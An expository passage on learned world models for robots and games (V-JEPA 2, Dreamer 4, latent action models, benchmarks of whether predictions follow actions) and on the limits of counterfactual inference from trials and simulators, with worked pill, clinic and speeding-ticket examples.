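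A simple video game shows why a little labelled data might be enough. Suppose a character can move left, right, up or down, and the player has four buttons, one for each move. A model that only watches the screen can learn what the four moves look like and that walls stop the character, but not which button produces which move. There are 24 ways to match the buttons to the moves. If each button always does the same thing, one labelled example for each of three buttons is enough to identify the right match. The model still needs records of somebody pressing the buttons, but it needs fewer of them because it has watched the video.

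### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied this approach to robots. They first trained an encoder, a network that turns video into numerical features, on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, a second network predicts the features of hidden parts of each clip from the visible parts. The target features come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that processes the complete clip. Predicting features instead of pixels lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass.

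The resulting model can fill in missing parts of a video but has no input for actions. In the second stage, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering a robot arm. Each action is a list of seven numbers that give the change in the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand between two frames a quarter of a second apart. The predictor learns to predict the features of the next frame from the earlier frames and the actions. The recordings included failed attempts, which were not labelled as failures.

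To give the robot a task, a person shows it a picture of the goal. The planner draws 800 random candidate actions, predicts the result of each, and calculates the distance

‖predicted features − features of the goal picture‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences. It then draws new candidates near the best ones and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new picture and plans again. Planning takes 16 seconds per action.

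Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy trained by behavioural cloning.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
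| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The robot succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it in the separate grasping test, so the success rates may depend a lot on the details of the set-up. For the placing tasks, the robot also received two pictures of intermediate goals.

Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings, while V-JEPA 2's second stage used only about 23,000. The comparison suggests that a system can do well with few labelled recordings. It doesn't show how much the internet video contributed, because V-JEPA 2 plans its actions, whereas Octo copies recorded ones. More video doesn't guarantee success. Nvidia's Cosmos model was trained on 20 million hours of video and then on robot data, yet it never managed to pick up and place either object. Cosmos needed four minutes to plan an action even with only 80 candidates per round, which may partly explain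 its failure.

The planner considered only movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were unusual in the training data. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the picture which way is the robot's left.

### Learning Minecraft without playing it

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, measured more directly how much action-labelled video a model needs. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft. They trained several versions on all the video but included the mouse and keyboard actions for only some of it. The table shows accuracy on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of a version trained with no actions and 100% that of a version trained with all of them.

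| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy | Similarity of visual structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | 100% | 100% |

Thus 4% of the labels gave most of the benefit. In another test, the labels covered only the game's ordinary landscape, but the model also watched unlabelled video of two other regions with different scenery, blocks and items. It still got 76% and 80% of the benefit in those regions. Pressing a key to walk forward presumably has much the same effect in all three regions, and the model could use that.

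Hafner and colleagues then trained an agent by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so that it practised only on predicted video. Over 1,000 hour-long test games, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced people need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, which takes roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. No earlier agent had found one using only recorded play of this kind. However, this agent's world model had learned from all 2,541 hours of labelled actions. The result with 100 hours concerns only prediction, so it does not show that an agent could find diamonds with so few labels.

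To keep the world model from learning false causes, the researchers withheld the player's task from it and trained it to predict from a random selection of play rather than one enriched with successes. Otherwise it might have learned that people who look for diamonds usually find them, regardless of their actions.

Dreamer 4 has an explicit world model, so researchers can examine what it has learned by having a person play inside it, without the kind of reconstruction used in the theorem on goal-reaching agents. A player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4, such as building a small wall, compared with five in Oasis, the largest earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis would add large structures that the player had never built. Its predictions followed what players often do next more than what this player was doing.

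### Codes for actions that nobody recorded

Some models learn from video without action labels. *Genie* (2024) presented an 11-billion-parameter model, trained on unlabelled internet videos, that generates worlds a user can control frame by frame. It does this with latent actions, which are codes the model learns for whatever changed between two frames.

One network takes two frames of a video and produces a short code. Another network takes only the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. The code is too short to contain the whole second frame, so training favours codes that describe the change between the frames. In a game where only the player's character moves, the codes may end up matching the player's buttons. Researchers can then use a small labelled dataset to learn which code corresponds to which real action.

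Problems arise when something else also moves. Suppose a video shows a robot arm with a person walking behind it. At each step, the arm moves left or right at random, which changes the picture by 1 unit in either direction. The person also steps left or right at random, but takes up more of the picture and changes it by 3 units. The code can hold only one bit. For any movement the code leaves out, the second network can only guess the midpoint, and training penalises the square of the error.

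| What the code records | Error for the arm | Error for the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm's movement | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| The person's movement | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training therefore produces a code for the person. Someone who tried to steer the robot with it would make the person walk instead.

A two-bit code could record both movements, but nothing in the video shows which bit records the robot arm's movement. Ten labelled steps would probably be enough to tell, since the chance that the person's steps always match the arm's commands, or always oppose them, is 1 in 512. But if the operator had always moved the arm in the same direction as the person, no amount of labelled data would show which bit was the arm's.

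Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* that the code in a simplified, linear latent action model records whichever changes vary most, whether they come from the agent, another agent or the background, provided the changes are uncorrelated with the first frame. More random behaviour in the recordings helps the code capture the agent's actions. If a player always jumps at a gap, the second network can predict the jump from the gap alone, so the code doesn't have to record it. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) likewise finds that information about outside events leaks into the codes, and describes strong outside changes as typical of ordinary video.

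In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested this on four simulated walking and running bodies. When they added moving backgrounds, camera shake and changes in the body's colour, a standard latent action method did worse than simple behavioural cloning trained on the few labelled recordings.

The researchers improved the method by enlarging the code from 128 to 8,192 numbers, among other changes. Because the code can't separate the agent from the background, they gave it room to record both. The real actions became about eight times easier to read from the code, but the resulting agents still did only slightly better than those that copied the labelled recordings. The researchers then used labels for 2.5% of the data while the model was learning its codes, as well as afterwards, to translate them. This raised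 performance by a factor of about 4.2, to 44% of what an agent with all the labels achieved.

Other researchers try to keep irrelevant changes out of the code without action labels. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) reports that moving backgrounds cut performance by a factor of 2.7, and that splitting the image into objects recovered part of the loss. *Segment to Focus* (2026) also aims to restore the codes without action labels. Such methods can help with scenery, but a second person in the video is also an object, so something still has to indicate which object the agent controls.

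### What the labelled data must contain

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) states two conditions under which predicting what follows an action also gives the effect of choosing it. There must be no hidden confounder, and the recordings must cover every combination of action and situation we want to ask about. Even then, the model learns average effects, not what would have happened in a particular case.

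Recordings of people can easily violate the first condition, as with the clinic's records. Dreamer 4's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds of video. If players usually turn round because they remember a tree behind them that they saw before then, the model could learn that turning round makes trees appear.

The second condition fails when the recordings come only from experts. Suppose an operator moves the hand to a cup and picks it up a thousand times without missing. These recordings fit the rule that the hand picks up the cup only if it goes to the right place, but they also fit the rule that the cup ends up in the hand wherever the hand goes. The two rules make different predictions only when the hand misses, and the recordings contain no misses.

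In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such gaps. They trained six world models on expert recordings from a simulator, then used the simulator to check the models' predictions for other actions. These included small changes to the expert's movements, expert movements from a different starting state, and arbitrary feasible movements.

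All six models did worse on the unfamiliar actions. Their errors in the position and rotation of the robot's hands rose by 0.022 to 0.048 metres, on a measure that includes a fixed penalty for visually broken videos. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the overall error from 0.071 to 0.037 for Motus and from 0.031 to 0.024 for DreamDojo. The extra training data contained the same general types of action as the test, so the improvement might not extend to other types.

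### Realistic video with the wrong outcome

A model that ignored its action input could still produce convincing video. If nearly every training recording shows a successful grasp, a video of a successful grasp will look right whatever action the model was given. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that VBench, a widely used family of tests for generated video, doesn't test responses to actions. Conversely, *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) points out that a model can reconstruct scenes poorly and still be good enough for planning.

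Several 2026 benchmarks test models' responses directly. *What-If World* (2026) gives a video model one starting image and two contrasting instructions, such as that a car accelerates or that it doesn't, without mentioning the result. *WorldMark* (2026) sends the same action sequences to ten interactive models and measures when each response begins, whether it goes in the commanded direction and whether it lasts.

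In *MiraBench* (2026), Yang, Shen and colleagues give robot world models actions that ought to fail, such as opening the gripper too early. The tendency to show success anyway, which they call optimism bias, was widespread among the 12 model configurations they tested. Picture quality was a poor guide to whether a model followed the actions it was given, and larger models were not reliably better.

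The most direct test compares predictions with real events. For *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded real robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. They gave seven world models the first image and the recorded actions, then compared the predicted video with what happened. About 40% of the attempts in the main test recordings had failed. The table gives scores out of 100 for one of the robots. Episodes last about two minutes.

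| Model | Outcomes, first 30 seconds | Outcomes, whole episode | Positions, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 73 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 38 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 25 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 29 |

The outcome score measures how many statements about the real result, such as "the gripper is holding the cup", are also true of the predicted video. GE-Sim 2.0 was clearly the best, but even this model often placed the arm correctly and got the result wrong. All the models had trained on recordings of this robot, and about a fifth of the recorded attempts were failures.

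GE-Sim 2.0 receives each action as a picture of where the robot's hand will be, which may help it follow movements. It also had the advantage of earlier training on a similar robot. On a different robot, Cosmos 3 scored higher on outcomes over whole episodes, 63 to 49.

Such errors matter more for planning than their average size suggests, because a planner that compares hundreds of candidate actions will tend to pick those whose outcomes the model overestimates. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to correct this in existing models. They took successful recordings of a simulated robot, kept the actions up to a certain point, and changed the rest, for example by loosening the grip. They ran each changed sequence to see whether it still succeeded, and trained the model on the results.

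On one set of tasks, the original model predicted success for 79% of the actions that failed. After the extra training, the figure was between 30% and 43% in four separate runs. On a physical arm, it was 33% after the extra training, compared with 90% for a model trained further only on successes. But a model can also lower this figure by predicting failure too often. On another set of tasks, the models predicted success for only 2.5% of failing actions but also predicted failure for about 99% of the actions that succeeded.

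Xu and colleagues measured the gap between the scores a model gave to successful and failing actions. The average gap was 0.014 when they added failures from the robot's ordinary attempts, and 0.124 when they added the same number of failures made by changing the actions in successful recordings. Data showing different actions tried from the same starting point evidently helps. A robot could collect such data itself if it could return everything to the same position after each attempt.

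## Does acting teach what would have happened otherwise?

After a failed grasp, a robot can put everything back in place and try a tighter grip. It will learn how often each grip works from that position, but not whether a tighter grip would have worked on the failed attempt, because friction and motor noise will be slightly different the second time. That question belongs to Pearl's counterfactual level, as does whether a particular smoker would be as alert had he never smoked. An agent can know the result of every experiment it could run and still be unable to answer such questions.

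### Two pills that no trial can tell apart

Let X be 1 if a patient takes a pill and Y be 1 if the patient recovers. Each patient also has a hidden value U, set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. In the inert model, Y = U, so the pill does nothing. In the mixed model, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when X and U differ.

| Hidden coin | Inert model, with pill | Inert model, without | Mixed model, with pill | Mixed model, without |
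|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | Stays ill | Stays ill | Recovers | Stays ill |
| U = 1 | Recovers | Recovers | Stays ill | Recovers |

In both models, half the patients recover if everyone takes the pill, and half recover if no one does. Even a trial with a billion patients would give the same results under either model. But the pill has no effect on anyone in the inert model, while in the mixed model it cures half the patients and harms the other half.

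Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability that X is both necessary and sufficient for Y. It is the share of people who would recover with the pill and would not recover without it:

PNS = P(Y_{X=1} = 1 and Y_{X=0} = 0)

Here Y_{X=1} is the outcome a patient would have with the pill, and Y_{X=0} the outcome the same patient would have without it. In the inert model the two outcomes are always equal, so PNS is 0. In the mixed model the pill cures exactly the patients with U = 0, so PNS is 0.5.

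Tian and Pearl also work out what a trial can say about this number:

max(0, P(Y=1|do(X=1)) − P(Y=1|do(X=0))) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(Y=1|do(X=1)), P(Y=0|do(X=0)))

The upper limit holds because the pill cannot cure more people than recover with it, or more than stay ill without it. For our pill, the lower limit is max(0, 0.5 − 0.5) = 0 and the upper limit is min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. The inert model is at the lower limit and the mixed model is at the upper, so no analysis of the trial could narrow the range. The trial constrains answers about individual patients even less. If a patient took the pill and recovered, the probability that she would have recovered without it is 1 in the inert model and 0 in the mixed one.

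The problem also arises with numerical outcomes. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a trial of different doses of a drug, in which average health rises from about 7.8 at dose 4 to 9.7 at dose 6, with the same random variation around the average at every dose. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5, which is 2.8 below average. If whatever held her back works the same way at every dose, she would have scored 6.9 at dose 6. If its effect instead reverses above dose 5, so that people who do badly on low doses do well on high ones, she would have scored 12.6. Because the random variation is symmetrical, both models predict the same results for every trial.

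This limits what we can conclude from an agent's competence. Nayebi proves that even an exact transition function does not generally settle counterfactuals. An agent that faced the two pills could bet perfectly on how many of the next ten patients will recover, and do just as well at every other goal of that kind, without knowing which model is true.

### Counterfactuals that an experimenter can sample

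The basic obstacle is that nobody can run an experiment in which the same person both receives a treatment and doesn't (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012, *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*). Giving an antidote and starting again does not help, because the patient may have developed a tolerance. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) turn this into the assumption that each case can pass through each causal mechanism only once. They then ask which counterfactual distributions an experimenter could still sample directly, and call these realizable.

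One method, used in the casino example, is to record what someone was about to do and then randomise what they actually do. This helps when the intention comes from a person, or from a policy whose inputs the learner can't see. It doesn't help a program that computes its choice from recorded inputs, because its intention contains no information beyond those inputs.

With only two options, a trial and ordinary records are enough to work out how a group of patients would have fared under the treatment they didn't get. In the clinic with two treatments, a trial would show that treatment 0 cures 40 of every 100 patients. In the records, doctors give it to 20 of every 100, and none of them recover. The 40 cures must all come from the 80 patients to whom doctors would give treatment 1, so treatment 0 would cure half of that group, compared with the 37.5% who recover under treatment 1 in the records.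 With three or more treatments, the subtraction gives only a combined figure for everyone whom the doctors would have treated differently. To separate these patients by the treatment their doctors would have chosen, the experimenter has to record each doctor's choice before assigning a treatment.

The other method changes the input that a single mechanism receives. Raghavan and Bareinboim give the example of software that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours, but a car's colour can also affect its speed, for instance because other drivers react differently to a red car. The auditors want to know how often the software would ticket a car that it detected as red but that had driven exactly as it did when blue.

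To answer this, the auditors film blue cars and recolour some of them red in the video. The cars have already driven past, so recolouring changes the footage the software receives but leaves their speed as it was when they were blue. Giving drivers red or blue cars at random would not answer the question, because the colour would then change both the driving and the footage. Comparing red and blue cars at the same speed does not work either if something hidden, such as an obstacle in the road, affects both the speed and the footage.

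Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software tickets 10% of blue cars, 14% of blue cars recoloured red, and 19% of cars that really are red. Assume also that nothing hidden influences both a car's colour and its speed or its tickets. The direct effect of colour on the software is then

P(ticket, seen as red, driven as blue) − P(ticket, blue) = 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04.

The other 5 points of the difference between real red and blue cars come from how they drive. The method works only if the software gets the colour entirely from the pixels the auditors change and the editing leaves no other traces that affect its decision.

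Raghavan and Bareinboim apply the same idea to a college that uses one model for admissions and another for scholarships. The college can give both models the same application under different names, and so check whether an admitted student's chance of a scholarship depends on perceived race. They simulated 1,000 pairs of models trained to satisfy fairness measures based on ordinary interventions, and nearly half still discriminated noticeably by the counterfactual measure. Models trained on the counterfactual measure itself nearly always passed.

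They also prove exactly which distributions such methods can sample, even when the experimenter can separately change the input to every mechanism. A distribution is realizable only if sampling it does not require the same variable under two different conditions. The ticket question passes this test because the speed mechanism runs once, with blue, and the ticket mechanism runs once, with red. The joint distribution of Y_{X=1} and Y_{X=0} always fails because it requires the same patient's recovery outcome under both X=1 and X=0. No experiment of this kind can therefore distinguish the inert pill from the mixed one.

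### Better decisions from counterfactual data

Realizable counterfactuals can improve an agent's choices. In another of Raghavan and Bareinboim's examples, a woman decides each evening whether to use a social media site on her computer or her phone, and wants to stay within a daily time limit. The site may be exploiting her habits. Her choice of device affects both the advertisements she sees and how long she stays on the site.

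| Strategy | Share of days within her limit |
|---|---|
| Follow her inclination | 65% |
| Choose a device regardless of her inclination | 70% |
| Note her inclination, then choose | 75% |
| Note her inclination, log in on a random device to see the advertisements, then choose | 80% |

The last strategy uses her inclination and the advertisements as clues to what the site is doing that day. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no strategy based on realizable data does better in problems of this form. In their simulations, a standard learning algorithm that was simply given both clues as extra context had much greater regret, so an agent also has to use what it knows about how the clues arise. More practice does not make up for ignoring the clues. In simulations for an earlier report, *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, Raghavan and Bareinboim found that the regret of an agent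 that considers only average effects keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits*, go further and treat changing the value that one mechanism receives as an action. The woman might use her computer with a browser that identifies itself to the advertising system as a phone. An agent with such options can do at least as well as one that must present the same value to every mechanism, but it has many more actions to try. Park and Lee use the causal graph to remove those that duplicate others or can never be best. In November 2026 they published a revised version that corrects some of the graphical statements, algorithms and proofs. They also emphasise there that researchers must state which of these actions an agent can perform, since a counterfactual can be well defined even if no experiment can produce it.

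*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that the remaining counterfactuals cannot be calculated from the realizable ones without assumptions about the form of the causal functions. If observations, experiments and a causal graph determine a counterfactual quantity exactly, an experimenter could in principle have sampled it. Without such assumptions, they therefore cannot exactly determine some quantities that people want for explaining decisions, such as how likely a driver who got a ticket would have been to get one in a car of another colour.

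Such data can still narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose the clinic's doctors give treatment 1 to 1,000 patients, of whom 375 recover and 625 do not. We know that treatment 0 would cure 500 of the 1,000, but not which ones. If those 500 include all 375 who recovered, treatment 0 would have cured only 125 of the other 625, or 20%. If all 500 are among the 625, it would have cured 80% of them. So the probability that treatment 0 would have cured a patient who did not recover is between 20% and 80%.

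Raghavan and Bareinboim use a simulated addiction programme to show how this can affect a decision about whether to offer counselling. The programme assigns different values to helping someone, harming someone and making no difference. Across the whole population, the average benefit of counselling could be anywhere from −1.3 to 1.6, so it isn't clear whether to offer it. The benefit is between 5.7 and 11.6 among people who would not normally get counselling, and between −2.5 and −0.1 among those who would. The programme should therefore counsel only the people who would normally go without. Because there are only two options, an ordinary trial combined with records should give the same ranges by subtraction. The programme would still have to find out what each new participant would normally receive.

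### Assumptions and simulators that close the gap

Nayebi notes that knowing the transition function is enough to answer counterfactuals when nothing is random, meaning that the next state is a fixed function of the current state and the action. An agent that could see each patient's coin would be in this position, because it could learn the table at the start of this section row by row. Whether an agent can answer a counterfactual therefore depends partly on what it can observe.

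Another way is to assume monotonicity, meaning that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Anyone who would recover without the pill would then also recover with it, so PNS equals the difference between the two recovery rates. For the pill in the first example, this difference is 0, so only the inert model fits. If a different drug raises recovery from 40% to 60%, PNS is between 0.2 and 0.6 without the assumption and exactly 0.2 with it. Tian and Pearl show that trials and records together can sometimes refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. In the clinic, treatment 0 happens to cure everyone whom treatment 1 cures, so the true answer for the patients who did not recover is 20%, the bottom of the range.

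An agent may also know how noise enters the system. If Y = f(X) + U, it can work out U from what happened, change X, and calculate Y again with the same U. This gives 6.9 for Alice. *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) looks for weaker conditions, because in robotics the same small disturbance can push an object in opposite directions depending on how the robot touches it. The paper proves that being able to recover the noise from the outcome is not enough. The models Y = U and Y = sign(X) × U, with symmetrical noise, both allow this and produce the same data, but give opposite counterfactuals. One also has to assume that a given value of U refers to the same hidden circumstances in every situation. The counterfactual depends largely on this assumption, and the example shows that data alone cannot establish it.

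Tan and colleagues' method did much better than a monotone one on artificial systems in which the noise changed direction. In a simulated task where a robot opens a door, it correctly predicted whether each altered attempt would succeed. In a pushing task where such reversals were rare, simpler models did as well or better. Tan and colleagues could check these predictions because the simulator could rerun each attempt with a different action.

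In a simulator, the same case can pass through a mechanism more than once. The simulator's randomness comes from a sequence of numbers fixed by a starting value, called the seed. If a program simulates the mixed pill, a researcher can run a patient with X = 1, run the same patient again with the same seed and X = 0, and see both outcomes. The auditors could do something similar by running the ticket software on both the blue and the red version of each clip. If the software is deterministic, they would learn which tickets depended on colour.

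The same seed doesn't always reproduce the same circumstances, because an action that makes the program draw an extra random number shifts every later number. A more serious problem is that a rerun shows what would have happened in the program, which may not hold for the system it imitates. A programmer who knows only the results of the pill trial could write either Y = U or Y = X xor U. Both programs would match the trial perfectly, but reruns would give opposite answers about every patient.

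This matters less when an agent uses counterfactuals only to find a better policy. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) describes an agent that infers the hidden circumstances of a past episode from what happened and then replays the episode with different actions. The paper shows that, averaged over many episodes, these replays give the correct interventional probabilities if the agent's model is right. An agent with the wrong pill model would also get the right average, 50%, because its errors about individual patients cancel out.

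Working out what a different action would have done can also be easier than predicting the future. It is hard to predict where a drone will end up in gusty wind, but once we have seen where it ended up, it is easier to say where slightly more thrust would have taken it. In a simple decision task, *Look Back* (2026) found that a model of this kind became easier to learn, relative to an ordinary world model, as the environment got noisier. The learned model replaced three of every four real interactions. *Look Back* predicts an advantage only when the effects of actions are more predictable than the rest of the environment.

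### Predicting counterfactuals in context

Trained networks can do this kind of replay with data in their input. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave small networks lists of pairs (x, y) from a system in which y = βx + u, with a different β in each list. For one pair in each list, the network had to predict what y would have been if x had been different. For example, if the list implies β = 2 and the pair is (3, 7), then u is 1, and y would have been 11 if x had been 5.

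A transformer with the design of GPT-2 learned to do this almost as accurately as possible. Three kinds of recurrent network also learned the task but needed more examples. Versions of the transformer without attention, the part that lets it copy information from elsewhere in its input, did no better than guessing the average. Deeper networks and more varied training data gave better results. Miller and colleagues also had some success with nonlinear functions, with noise that multiplies the effect instead of adding to it, and with sequences that change over time.

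In all these tasks, one can recover the noise from the outcome, and training included the correct counterfactual answers. The networks therefore learned to apply a rule their designers had chosen. A network trained only on additive noise would put Alice's counterfactual score at 6.9, even if the correct score was 12.6.

*CAFE* (2026) allows for more uncertainty. It trains a transformer on many simulated systems with additive noise to give a probability for each possible outcome for the individual. Even with additive noise and no hidden variables, different causal graphs can fit the same records and imply different counterfactuals, and the network then spreads its probability over them. But its probabilities cover only the kinds of system it was trained on. If we trained a similar network on equal numbers of inert and mixed pills, its best estimate for a patient who took the pill and recovered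 would be a 50% chance that she would have recovered without it, and no amount of trial data in its input would change this.

Some systems described as counterfactual predict average outcomes rather than what would have happened in a particular case. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) predicts how patients with a given medical history would respond, on average, to a series of treatments, which a trial could test. Its predictions were competitive with those of methods trained separately for each simulated disease, in simulators of cancer, HIV and the blood thinner warfarin that can run alternative treatments from the same point. With real intensive-care records, only predictions for treatments that patients had received could be checked.

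### Do agents need counterfactuals?

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal analysis should keep to the interventional level and, as De Lara reports, called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical". A good argument for this view is that a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the pill needs to know how likely recovery is with and without it, given everything known about the patient. Under both pill models, the chance of recovery is 50% either way, so a doctor who wants as many patients as possible to recover doesn't need to know which model is true.

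Dawid's view can accommodate choices based on inclination, although they look like an exception. We can treat the inclination as one more fact that the agent observes before acting, and ask what each action would do for people with that inclination. This is an ordinary interventional question about a slightly larger system. Raghavan and Bareinboim's work shows that some quantities long classed as counterfactual are testable, so the charge of metaphysics does not apply to them. It also proves that the charge is partly justified for the others, including PNS, since no experiment can measure them without further assumptions.

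However, people sometimes care about more than how many patients recover. Suppose a regulator considers harming a patient twice as bad as curing one is good. The inert pill has a value of zero. The mixed pill cures half the patients and harms the other half, for an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the regulator should ban it. This decision depends on a counterfactual that no trial can settle. Dawid could reply that the regulator should not base decisions on a distinction that nobody can detect, but many people think doctors should avoid causing harm even when others benefit equally.

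Blame also depends on counterfactuals, as when a court has to decide whether a worker would have become ill without exposure to a chemical. Tian and Pearl show that trial-like data can sometimes answer this well enough. If exposure raises the rate of a disease from 1% to 3%, and nothing confounds the comparison, at least two thirds of the exposed people who became ill would have stayed well without it. Courts have often required that exposure more than double the risk, which guarantees a probability of more than one half that an exposed person who became ill would otherwise have stayed well. The rule is cautious because the true probability may be much higher than this minimum.

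De Lara adds credit and individual fairness to the list of ideas that rely on counterfactuals. He proposes that analysts treat the untestable part of a counterfactual model as an explicit choice, separate from the part that experiments can check. For Alice, an analyst would first estimate the average effect of each dose from the trial, then state whether they assume people keep their rank when the dose changes. Anyone who disagreed with that assumption could replace it without refitting the rest of the model.

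An AI agent that explains its own mistakes faces the same problem, but sometimes has better evidence than a doctor. If a coding agent deletes a file and a program then crashes, its developers may be able to restore the computer's earlier state, keep the file, and run everything again with the same random seeds. They can do this only for the parts of the system they control. If the agent emailed someone who then called off a business deal, the developers can't restore that person's earlier state of mind to see whether the deal would have gone ahead without the email.
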